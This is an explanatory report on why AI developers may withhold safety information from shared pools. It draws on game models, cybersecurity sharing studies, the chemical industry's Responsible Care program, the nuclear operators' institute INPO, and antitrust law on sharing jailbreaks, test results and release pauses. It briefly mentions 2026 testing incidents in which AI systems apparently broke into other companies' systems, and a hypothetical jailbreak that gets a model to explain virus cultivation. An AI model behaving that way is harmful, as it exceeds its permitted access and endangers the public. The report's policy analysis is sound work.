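A firm that withholds once saves 5. If the others find out, it loses 10 in every later quarter, and that loss is worth the following amount today:

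10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ/(1 − δ)

The firm does better to share if the saving is no greater than the expected loss:

5 ≤ q × 10δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and dividing by 5 gives 1 − δ ≤ 2qδ, so sharing holds if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q)

A firm that plans to withhold every quarter until the others catch it expects 15/(1 − δ(1 − q)), while a firm that always shares gets 10/(1 − δ). Setting these equal gives the same threshold as before.

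If discovery is certain (q = 1), a firm will share only if its discount factor is at least 0.33, which almost any firm's would be. If the chance of discovery is 10% (q = 0.1), the discount factor has to be at least 0.83. If there is no chance of discovery (q = 0), no firm that prefers money now to money later will share.

Withholding is hard to detect because the other members see only the reports that a firm shares, and they cannot tell a firm that is hiding something from one that has found nothing. They can discover it only if the same fact reaches them some other way, as when a newspaper asked Google about its testing incidents in 2026. In aviation, radar can reveal a close encounter that no pilot reported. Without another source like these, q may be very low.

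Members could punish any firm that shares nothing, but they would often punish honest firms that had found nothing. If each of six firms has a 20% chance of finding nothing in a given quarter, the chance that all six have something to share is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A pool that ended whenever a member shared nothing would therefore probably break up in its first quarter.

### How patient are real firms?

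Ordinary commercial discounting does little to discourage sharing in this game. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a quarterly discount factor of about 0.976, and it would share as long as the risk of exposure, q, was at least 1.2%.

However, the discount factor also has to reflect the chance that the pool will still matter to the firm next quarter. If there is a 30% chance each quarter that the pool will collapse or that the firm will stop needing it, the factor falls to about 0.68, and q has to be at least 23%. An AI developer that expects the next year to decide its place in the market may value future warnings even less.

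Real findings also differ in how much sharing them harms the firm. Suppose the patient company has a rare finding that reveals an embarrassing failure, so that it would lose 100 by sharing it instead of 5. It will share this finding only if q is at least 24%, twenty times the threshold for an ordinary one. A firm could therefore send routine reports every week and remain a member in good standing while holding back the one report that the others most need, and counting its reports would not reveal this.

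### Sharing can change what firms spend

In the game, each firm's finding simply arrives. Real firms decide how much to spend on looking for problems and fixing them, and they may spend less when others help. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled this choice for two firms that want to prevent computer breaches. Each firm chooses its spending to minimize

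(chance of a breach × loss from a breach) + spending on security

Spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. When a firm shares information, part of its spending also protects its partner.

In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on their own, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends about 6.67 and gets the equivalent of 3.33 from the other, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

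Sharing can also raise or lower security, depending on how well one firm's information substitutes for the other's spending. In one of the paper's examples, a breach costs the firm 100. When its partner shares, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm's expected total cost still falls, from about 1.89 to 1.75, but its customers may not benefit, because that total excludes their losses from a breach. An AI developer that receives its rivals' collections of jailbreaks could likewise save money by doing less testing of its own, and the public would bear part of any added risk.

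Gordon and colleagues then let each firm choose how much to share, and concluded that neither would share anything. In the example with spending of 10, suppose the first firm stops sharing while the second continues. The second firm now gets no help and spends 10. The first gets half the benefit of that spending, so it needs to spend only 5 instead of 6.67. Sharing costs the first firm nothing directly, but withholding still saves it money because the uninformed second firm does more work, which benefits the first.

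In a 2002 survey, fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) after a security incident, and about 48% said they notified no one. This is only weak evidence of free-riding, because some of the respondents' companies may not have belonged to an ISAC.

### When sharing and spending reinforce each other

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result. It models two firms that sell competing products. Each firm first decides how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then sets its price.

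One economic model assumes that customers feel safer buying from a firm when its competitor shares security information with it. If one firm shares, its rival's customers are more confident and the rival can charge more. This weakens price competition, so the first firm can also charge more. The rival responds by sharing more and spending more on security itself, so sharing and security spending reinforce each other.

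The more a firm shares, the greater its risk of a leak that drives customers away, so the firms share some information but never all of it. They share more when they are larger and when their products are closer substitutes, because they then have more to gain from avoiding a price war.

| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for customers | None | Competition on price |
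| Effect of a partner's information | Replaces some of the firm's own spending | Cuts the cost of security and reassures the firm's customers |
| Drawback of sharing | The partner spends less, so there is less to learn from it | Leaks may cost the firm customers |
| Effect of sharing on security spending | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Sharing when firms choose freely | None | Some, but not all |

The hopeful result depends on sharing reassuring customers. If it doesn't, Gal-Or and Ghose find that the firms share nothing. The result also weakens if a firm's security costs grow with its sales, as they might if an outside provider charges by the firm's size. Shared information then lowers the rival's cost on every sale, so the rival can cut its prices, and firms behave much more like the free-riders in the earlier model.

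Most bank customers probably don't know whether their bank sends useful reports to FS-ISAC. Reassuring customers is a more plausible motive for sharing when those customers are large companies that question their suppliers about security. Even they could not reward an AI developer for what it contributes through the Frontier Model Forum, because the forum does not publish members' contributions. They could reward the developer only for being a member, and free-riders are members too. Reassuring customers also gives the federal agencies that left Automated Indicator Sharing no reason to share.

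Both models leave out another way sharing might raise spending. A company that doesn't know which attacks to expect may put off buying defenses, and other companies' reports could give it enough information to act. Someone would have to compare companies' spending before and after they joined a pool to find out which effect is larger.

Gal-Or and Ghose also compared a body that coordinates sharing to maximize its members' joint profits with one that aims to serve society as a whole. The profit-seeking body gets firms to share more than they would alone, because it counts the benefits to other members, but less than would be best for society, because it ignores some of the benefit to customers. A consortium may therefore prevent much of the free-riding among its members and still produce too little safety for everyone else.

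### Fear of punishment and loss of a lead

Even a firm that is willing to do its share of the work may withhold safety information because it fears legal trouble or helping a competitor.

If sharing any finding carried a 1% chance of a lawsuit that costs 1,000, the expected cost of sharing for each of the six firms in the earlier example would rise from 5 to 15. Each firm would then gain 15 − 15 = 0 when all six share, so a threat to end the sharing would not deter any of them from withholding. A law that kept the reports out of court would restore the gain of 10, but it would not end free-riding, because each firm could still save 5 by withholding.

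Fear can also keep safety information from reaching a firm's managers, who then cannot share it with other firms. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, commissioned a survey of its crews a few weeks before the rig exploded in April 2010. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) reported that 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The airlines' ASAP programs address this fear directly.

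Firms may also withhold information because they are rivals. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left rivalry out of their model, but they noted that a firm that profits from its rival's breach would have reason enough not to share. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a software security company called NGSS cut its ties in 2003 with CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security flaws. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed its information about vulnerabilities to outsiders, including potential competitors. De-identification would have helped little, since a competitor can use a technical finding without knowing who made it.

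Outsiders can't tell from an organization's silence which of these reasons explains it, and a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, immunity from lawsuits won't persuade a federal agency that doesn't want to spend staff time preparing reports, and a fee for not reporting won't persuade a company whose lawyers expect a report to cost it millions.

In the 2026 AI testing incidents, fear of being blamed for breaking into other companies' systems would have been a more understandable reason for firms to stay silent than protecting a lead over competitors.

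### Responsible Care

The chemical industry gave researchers an unusually good chance to measure how members of a voluntary program behave. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes covering pollution, worker safety, emergencies and other matters. Every member of the association had to take part.

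Responsible Care was broader than a safety information pool, although the association held workshops where firms exchanged methods. It had the same free-riding problem. Every chemical company benefits if the public trusts the industry, but each would rather have the others pay for the improvements that earn that trust.

The association had few ways to deal with this, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets that firms had to meet. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the program's first decade.

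King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether gentle pressure was enough to stop firms from free-riding. They used emissions that 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and type of product, so that a large paint factory was compared with other large paint factories.

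Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the program. In the main analysis, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members did not improve any faster after the program began than before. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

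The evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members is weaker than the evidence that the program did not speed up their improvement. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depended on the small number of firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

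The program's effect is also hard to judge because of the type of firm that joins. If companies that find pollution hard to reduce join to get help, members will improve slowly even if the program is useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this. One of their methods used conditions at a company's other plants, which could influence its decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, pressure on a company in New Jersey might lead it to join the program without changing anything at its plant in Louisiana.

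Their data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants was falling by an average of 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of progress. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average reduction, and it found an increase in only some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase therefore seems to depend on the data and the method, but none of this work found that the program reduced pollution.

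The results for accidents are better. For the same years, one estimate is that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, and a more cautious method gives about 0.7. This may be because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company that learns at a workshop how to prevent explosions therefore has a selfish reason to use the knowledge. If so, voluntary sharing should work best for dangers that hurt the firm itself, and an AI developer has less selfish reason to prevent harms that fall mostly on strangers.

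The association later tightened the program. By 2005 it required all participants to be certified by independent third parties, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had found that the research helped to improve the program.

That research was possible only because factories had to report their emissions to the government. King and Lenox pointed out that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. The association's own records were companies' self-assessments, which could not have shown that members were no better than other companies.

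### How nuclear operators police one another

US nuclear operators chose a much more intrusive arrangement. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and every organization licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the country has belonged to it since. INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants.

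INPO sends teams, which include staff from other operators, to examine each plant rather than waiting for its 22 members to disclose their weaknesses. The team compares what it finds with INPO's standards, which often go beyond what the law requires. INPO gives the operator a written report and an overall numerical rating, and later checks that the operator has fixed the problems. It also expects members to report events at their plants promptly and in detail. In the six-firm game, the visits raise q, because an operator that has kept a problem to itself knows that experts from other companies will soon inspect its plant.

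A poor rating has consequences even though INPO keeps its reports confidential. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO showed the ratings to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to face peers who knew about it. The ratings also affect what members pay for insurance. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, which checks them for problems that could affect whether it will cover a plant.

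If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the member's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. If an operator has not reported a violation of federal rules, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

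Reporting to the regulator could make operators less candid, for the same reason that airlines did not want FAA inspectors to see their data. INPO limits this effect by passing on violations but keeping most criticism private. An operator that meets the law but falls short of INPO's higher standards can discuss its weaknesses with visiting experts without giving the regulator grounds to act against it. It would also gain little by hiding a fault that the visitors were likely to find.

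Rees judged INPO a surprising success, and the industry has greatly improved since 1979. INPO reports that the typical plant now produces more than 93% of the electricity it could generate, and that worker accident rates are near record lows. It also admits that halving the number of serious events from their 2021 level is proving difficult.

None of these figures isolates INPO's contribution. All operators belonged to it and the NRC oversaw all of them, so there was no outside group of plants for comparison, as there was in the chemical industry. INPO's account of its own success also calls for some caution. The case for INPO rests mostly on its methods. People who understand reactors inspect every plant, and operators that ignore them face consequences.

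INPO also had favorable conditions. King and Lenox noted that it had far fewer members than the chemical program and that government regulation reduced competition among them. The members knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO could also rely on the NRC, which had the power to close a plant and which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." Leading AI developers are few, and a disaster at one could hurt them all, but they compete fiercely, and no US agency licenses their models as the NRC licenses reactors.

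### Remedies that firms can use themselves

The easiest remedy is reciprocity, which means giving information only to those who supply it. ASIAS, for example, reserves its benchmarks for members that keep sending data. Reciprocity suits data that members send continuously, because everyone notices when a member stops. It does little to get an otherwise cooperative member to share a single embarrassing report. It can also shut out small organizations that have nothing new to offer but badly need warnings.

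A refundable deposit would discourage free-riding, unlike an ordinary membership fee. If each of the six firms pays 6 at the start of the quarter and gets it back when it shares a finding, a firm that shares still gains 10. A lone withholder now gains 15 − 6 = 9, so sharing is better. Nobody has to discover what a firm withheld, because refunds depend only on what firms share. But a firm that honestly found nothing would lose its deposit, and others might send trivial findings to recover theirs. A deposit of 6 also wouldn't persuade a firm to share a finding that costs it 100 to reveal.

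Gordon and colleagues proposed a more ambitious charge. Each member would pay for the actual losses that breaches cause the other members, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. If everyone did so, the payments would cancel out on average. A breach at another firm would cost a member as much as a breach of its own, so it would want to share everything that might prevent one. To run the scheme, though, the pool would have to estimate how sharing and spending affect the risk and verify every member's losses, which would require competing firms to show it their accounts.

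Expulsion is a more believable threat than ending all sharing because it doesn't hurt the firms that carry it out. With one withholder among the six firms, the five that share each gain 4 × 3 − 5 = 7. They still gain 7 each if they expel the withholder, but get nothing if they stop sharing altogether. Expulsion may harm the public, though, because the expelled firm goes on selling its product without the others' warnings, and the pool loses any chance of hearing about that firm's failures.

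The threat of expulsion also works only on firms that value their membership. The chemical association never expelled a member, and a company that left would have gone on making chemicals much as before. INPO's members have more to lose because their insurer relies on INPO's evaluations. Private insurers could play a similar role in other industries if firms needed their coverage and the insurers knew enough to judge the risk.

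Inspection by peers or a hired third party is the most direct remedy for hidden information. Firms can agree to it without government help, as the nuclear operators did. AI developers could let outside experts search their testing records for unreported incidents. But each firm would have to agree, and the one with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

### Remedies that need an outside authority

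Firms that cooperate voluntarily can do little about one that prefers to leave. Only a public authority can demand records from a company that refuses to join, or impose a penalty that a member can't escape by resigning. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, argues that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing the free-riding minority to comply. A willing firm will be less inclined to spend money on safety if it sees a rival avoid the expense without consequences.

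Protection from legal risk also has to come from government. Members of a pool can promise not to sue one another, but they cannot stop a customer from suing or a court from demanding a report. The FAA needed a federal statute before it could keep volunteered information from the public. Such protection makes firms less afraid to report, but a government that grants it without also making it harder for them to withhold information may not get many more reports.

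King and Lenox suggested that independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups could provide an outside check in place of a regulator, acting as "informed outsiders", if they had enough information to judge individual firms. They would still need someone else to supply that information, which in the chemical industry came from reports required by federal law.

Government can also strengthen a consortium without running it. The Tuck School of Business reports King's view that effective programs rely on the threat of regulation or on pressure from outside groups, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. INPO had a regulator behind it and experts inside the plants. In its first decade, Responsible Care had no third-party checks and never used a penalty. King and Lenox attributed this partly to antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors may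 punish one another.

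## Does antitrust law prevent rivals from sharing safety information?

US antitrust law generally allows competitors to warn one another about a danger. It is much stricter about agreements to hold back products, even for safety reasons. AI developers and their critics often call both "safety coordination", which makes the legal obstacle to sharing information look larger than it is.

The main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. It also covers only agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a product does not violate it.

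The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both bring civil antitrust cases, and the DOJ can also prosecute crimes. States and private parties can sue too. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, and those who win can collect three times their losses. Customers can therefore sue a company even when federal officials approve of what it is doing.

Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, for example by improving a product, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are normally illegal per se, which means that courts skip this inquiry and do not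 consider a justification.

### When exchanging information is unlawful

Competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging information even if they never agree on what to do with it. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the defendants were 18 manufacturers that shipped about 90 percent of the cardboard boxes from plants in the Southeast. A defendant would ask a rival what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and the rival usually answered because it expected the same favor in return. They had no agreement on prices, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because the exchange kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have.

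Suppose a buyer pays its supplier $100 for a batch of boxes. A rival that does not know this price might bid $90 to be fairly sure of winning the order. If the supplier tells the rival its price, the rival can bid $99 and still win, so the buyer saves $1 instead of $10.

*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) concerned plasterboard makers who telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering particular customers. The Supreme Court said that exchanging information is not illegal per se, since it can make a market more competitive. It said judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that exchanges of current prices are the most dangerous to competition. The Court also held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent, not just an effect on prices. Engineers who share information about security flaws in good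 faith are therefore unlikely to be convicted of a crime under antitrust law.

Leading AI developers face more antitrust risk when they share information because there are few of them, and a few firms can coordinate more easily than many. The nature of safety information usually reduces that risk.

Having a neutral third party handle the data reduces the antitrust risk but does not remove it. For many years the DOJ and the FTC promised not to challenge certain surveys of prices and costs in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published statistic had to combine figures from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25 percent of it. A survey in which one provider supplied 40 percent of the data behind a statistic would not have qualified, even if a third party ran it.

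The agencies withdrew that promise in 2023. The same year, the DOJ sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat processors and sent them combined reports, alleging that processors could identify their rivals in the data. De-identification therefore gives less legal protection than it once did. A three-month delay would also make most security warnings too late to be useful, although they contain little of the price information that made the delay necessary.

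### Why a safety motive is not enough

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing for work on price. The society argued that engineers who won jobs with low bids would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and Congress has already decided that competition is good. The Court said that exceptions to the Sherman Act for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

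An AI developer that defended a joint delay by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous would be making the same argument the engineers made. The argument may be correct as a matter of policy, but the developer would have to present it to Congress.

A court can still consider safety in an antitrust case when it improves what customers get. If two developers share a way to block an attack, both sell a more secure product and still compete on price, quality and speed. The court can treat that improvement as a benefit to competition without having to decide whether competition itself is dangerous.

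Courts have reason to be wary when competitors cite safety. In 1969 the DOJ accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled that year without admitting the accusation. In a later case, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to vote at a fire-safety association's meeting against approving plastic conduit, a cheaper rival product. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but they also stood to lose sales. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from the antitrust suit that followed.

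### A jailbreak and its fix

Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. It sends OpenAI the jailbreak and a description of the filter that blocks it. OpenAI learns nothing about Anthropic's prices, customers or release dates, and is free to use the filter or ignore it. A plaintiff would struggle to show that this exchange harms competition.

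The best argument for harm is that sharing weakens competition over safety, because a firm may invest less in safeguards if its rivals get them for free. Gordon and colleagues modeled this effect. But a court would have to weigh that harm against the benefit of more secure products for all the firms' customers, and it would probably uphold the exchange. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, likewise considers exchanges of incident reports unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is limited to safety and security, and mostly covers this kind of exchange.

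The firms could make a harmless exchange risky by adding commercial terms. If they agreed not to advertise better safeguards than one another, or agreed that all would charge customers extra for the filter, they would be restricting competition, even if the warning they shared was useful.

A warning about a supplier needs similar care. Suppose one developer had warned the others about Irregular's test environment in 2026, and the developers had then agreed to stop hiring Irregular. The company could have accused them of a boycott. Each developer should decide separately whether to keep hiring a supplier it has been warned about.

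### Test results for an unreleased model

Suppose OpenAI tests an unreleased model and finds that it helps beginners plan a biological attack far more than earlier models did. Other developers might be close to creating the same ability without knowing it. If they knew about this result, they could run the same test before releasing anything.

But rivals also learn from the result how capable OpenAI's next model is and perhaps when to expect it. Suppose Google has a competing model ready for March and learns that OpenAI's will not be safe to release until June. Google can now wait until June without losing customers to OpenAI. The public may be safer if Google uses the three months for safety testing, but if it only saves money, customers wait longer for a better product and get nothing in return. Antitrust law treats the loss of competitive pressure as a harm in both cases, though many people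 who worry about AI would welcome it if the time went to safety testing.

Knowing a rival's position can also make a race more dangerous. In a 2013 model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that teams took greater risks when they knew one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind can try to catch up by skipping precautions. This weakens the safety case for sharing exact results, whether or not antitrust law allows it.

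A developer can remove much of the antitrust risk and keep most of the safety value by leaving commercial details out of what it shares. Other firms need to know the testing method, the kind of danger and any safeguard that worked, but not the model's score on commercial tasks, its size or its planned release date. The developer could also send the full result to a data steward, who would tell the other firms only that they should run a certain test. Because there are so few leading developers, recipients might still guess whose model had prompted the alert, but they would learn much less about the model.

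Courts would probably judge this exchange under the rule of reason, and the outcome would depend on such details. Waiting to share until the model is on sale would remove most of the legal concern, but by then another firm might have released a model with the same dangerous ability.

### An agreement to delay release

The antitrust risk is greatest when developers agree to hold a product back. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that developers pause work whenever one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They described four ways to arrange this, and Felstead assessed the risk of each.

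| Arrangement | How developers come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when a model fails | Considerable, because courts may treat it as an illegal restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises the same auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Still substantial, though an independent auditor strengthens the case for the rule of reason |
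| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for complying with it |

A separate contract with an auditor does not remove the problem, because one developer's failed test would still take another's product off the market. The developers could argue for the rule of reason by pointing out that courts have little experience with such arrangements. The Supreme Court has sometimes declined to apply the per se rule for that reason, or because competitors had to cooperate for the product to exist. Sports teams, for example, must agree on the rules of the game.

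Even if the developers won that argument, they would still have to show that their pause helps competition, and under *Professional Engineers* they could not argue that less competition is safer. Their case might be stronger if the pause were short, applied only to a model that had failed a published test, and gave buyers a safer product than they would otherwise get.

The antitrust risk rises from sharing a jailbreak, to sharing test results, to agreeing on a delay, because the firms give up more of their independence each time. After receiving a jailbreak, OpenAI still decides alone what to sell and when. A rival's test results make it easier for OpenAI to match its plans to the rival's, even if neither says so. Under an agreement to delay, OpenAI can no longer release the model without breaking a promise to its competitors.

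Outsiders can still find it hard to tell lawful information sharing from an illegal agreement. Suppose three developers receive the same warning and all postpone their releases within a week. They have done nothing unlawful if each made its own decision, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behavior alone does not establish an agreement. But a plaintiff could cite the messages they exchanged beforehand as evidence of one. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping release dates out of the channel and recording their own reasons for each delay. Smaller firms may decide that this legal work costs more than the warnings are worth.

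### Expelling a member

Antitrust law also limits how a pool can punish free-riders, because competitors that shut out another competitor may be conducting an illegal boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal. Such an expulsion is much harder to defend if the group has market power or controls something that firms need in order to compete.

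A safety pool could expel a member that never reports, as long as the firm can still compete without the pool's warnings. If nobody can build a safe product without those warnings, the threat of expulsion becomes more effective, but carrying it out becomes legally riskier. Written rules and a chance to appeal would help the pool show that it was enforcing a duty to contribute rather than trying to get rid of a rival.

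### What reassurance already exists

In April 2014 the DOJ and the FTC issued a joint policy statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. They said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details of a threat are very different from prices or business plans. The statement mostly applied existing law, but companies could use it to reassure their lawyers. It drew on a 2000 letter in which the DOJ told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge the institute's plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information.

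That document was a business review letter. A company describes a plan to the DOJ, which replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that fear of the last answer may be one reason AI developers have not requested a letter. If the DOJ declined to say, a developer would have told the authorities about its plan and gained only more uncertainty. Even a favorable letter states only the department's present intention, and it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

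Congress has offered stronger protection for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the DOJ and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not triple damages. Felstead concludes that the act would probably cover joint work on methods for attacking and testing models. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a pause.

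Lower damages could make firms more willing to share. In the earlier game with six firms, a 1 percent chance of a lawsuit costing 1,000 raised the cost of sharing from 5 to 15 and eliminated each firm's gain. If the 1,000 consisted entirely of triple damages, notification would cut it to about 333. Sharing would then cost about 8.3, and each firm would gain about 6.7 when all six shared.

The act also protects organizations that develop technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning could qualify while its members remained exposed to triple damages. To qualify, it would have to follow open and balanced procedures, which might be difficult for a body run by a few leading developers.

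Companies lost one source of reassurance in December 2024, when the DOJ and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would apply the rule of reason and described "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to cause harm, including those whose members together held no more than 20 percent of a market. Felstead points out that these zones would probably not have helped the leading AI developers, because their combined share is too large.

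The withdrawal did not change the law, since the guidelines never bound the courts, but it removed a document that lawyers had used for 24 years to tell clients what was legally safe. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, and Felstead hoped the change of leadership would lead to a replacement with specific advice on AI safety. In November 2026, antitrust experts were still calling for guidance on how the law applies to cooperation among AI developers.

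### The 2015 exemption and its lapses

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further than the agencies' statement. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. This exemption binds private plaintiffs as well as the government. The act does not allow companies to exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

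AI developers can rely on the exemption for some of what they share. It covers technical traces of an attempt to steal a model, because the theft targets a computer system. It probably does not cover a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a virus, because the act concerns threats to the security of information systems, and the model's computers keep working normally. The exemption is even less likely to cover a test result showing that a model could help a terrorist.

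The act has also become unreliable. It expired at the end of September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress restored it when the shutdown ended in November. It has since lapsed a second time, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). In September 2026 a temporary funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

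The act was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but would expire within days unless Congress extended it. A coalition of 35 industry groups was pressing for an extension (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, 2026). The groups wanted a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

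Industry groups and federal officials had warned that a lapse could discourage companies from sharing (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). It is much less clear whether sharing fell. The inspector general's annual figures for the government's exchange stop at 2024, before the first lapse, and most ISACs do not publish how much their members contribute. Even a measured fall would not show that antitrust concerns were responsible, because the act's protections against other lawsuits over sharing lapsed at the same time, and the shutdown disrupted the government's side of the exchange.

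The antitrust exemption seems helpful but not essential. ISACs operated for about 15 years before Congress passed it, and in that time they exchanged the kind of technical information that the agencies described as low-risk in 2014.

### European law

European law considers benefits to consumers more explicitly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Exchanging future prices can be illegal without proof that it affected the market, while authorities normally have to examine the likely effects of a technical exchange. A restrictive agreement can still be lawful if it improves a product or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Sharing a jailbreak would probably be lawful. Companies that agreed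 to a joint delay could argue that it met these four conditions, but they would have to prove each one and could be fined up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover if they failed.

### The dispute over an exemption for AI

Felstead argues that uncertainty may deter AI developers from cooperating even where the law would allow it. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one remedy, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, modeled on the 2015 exemption. It would protect the exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" when the purpose is to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. The institute proposes letting the DOJ and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the act would otherwise protect.

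The draft would clearly help a developer that wanted to share a jailbreak or a test result. Its reference to "assistance" is less precise, and a developer might claim that it was assisting with a risk by delaying its own model, although "assistance" is a poor description of a promise not to sell something. Congress could settle this by stating that the exemption does not cover agreements on release dates or the pace of development.

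Felstead gives little evidence of how often antitrust fears have stopped developers from sharing safety information. Anthropic had twice asked for clearer rules, which shows that its lawyers were concerned. But Felstead gives no example of a developer withholding a safety warning because of antitrust law, and accepts that courts would probably uphold most cooperation on safety.

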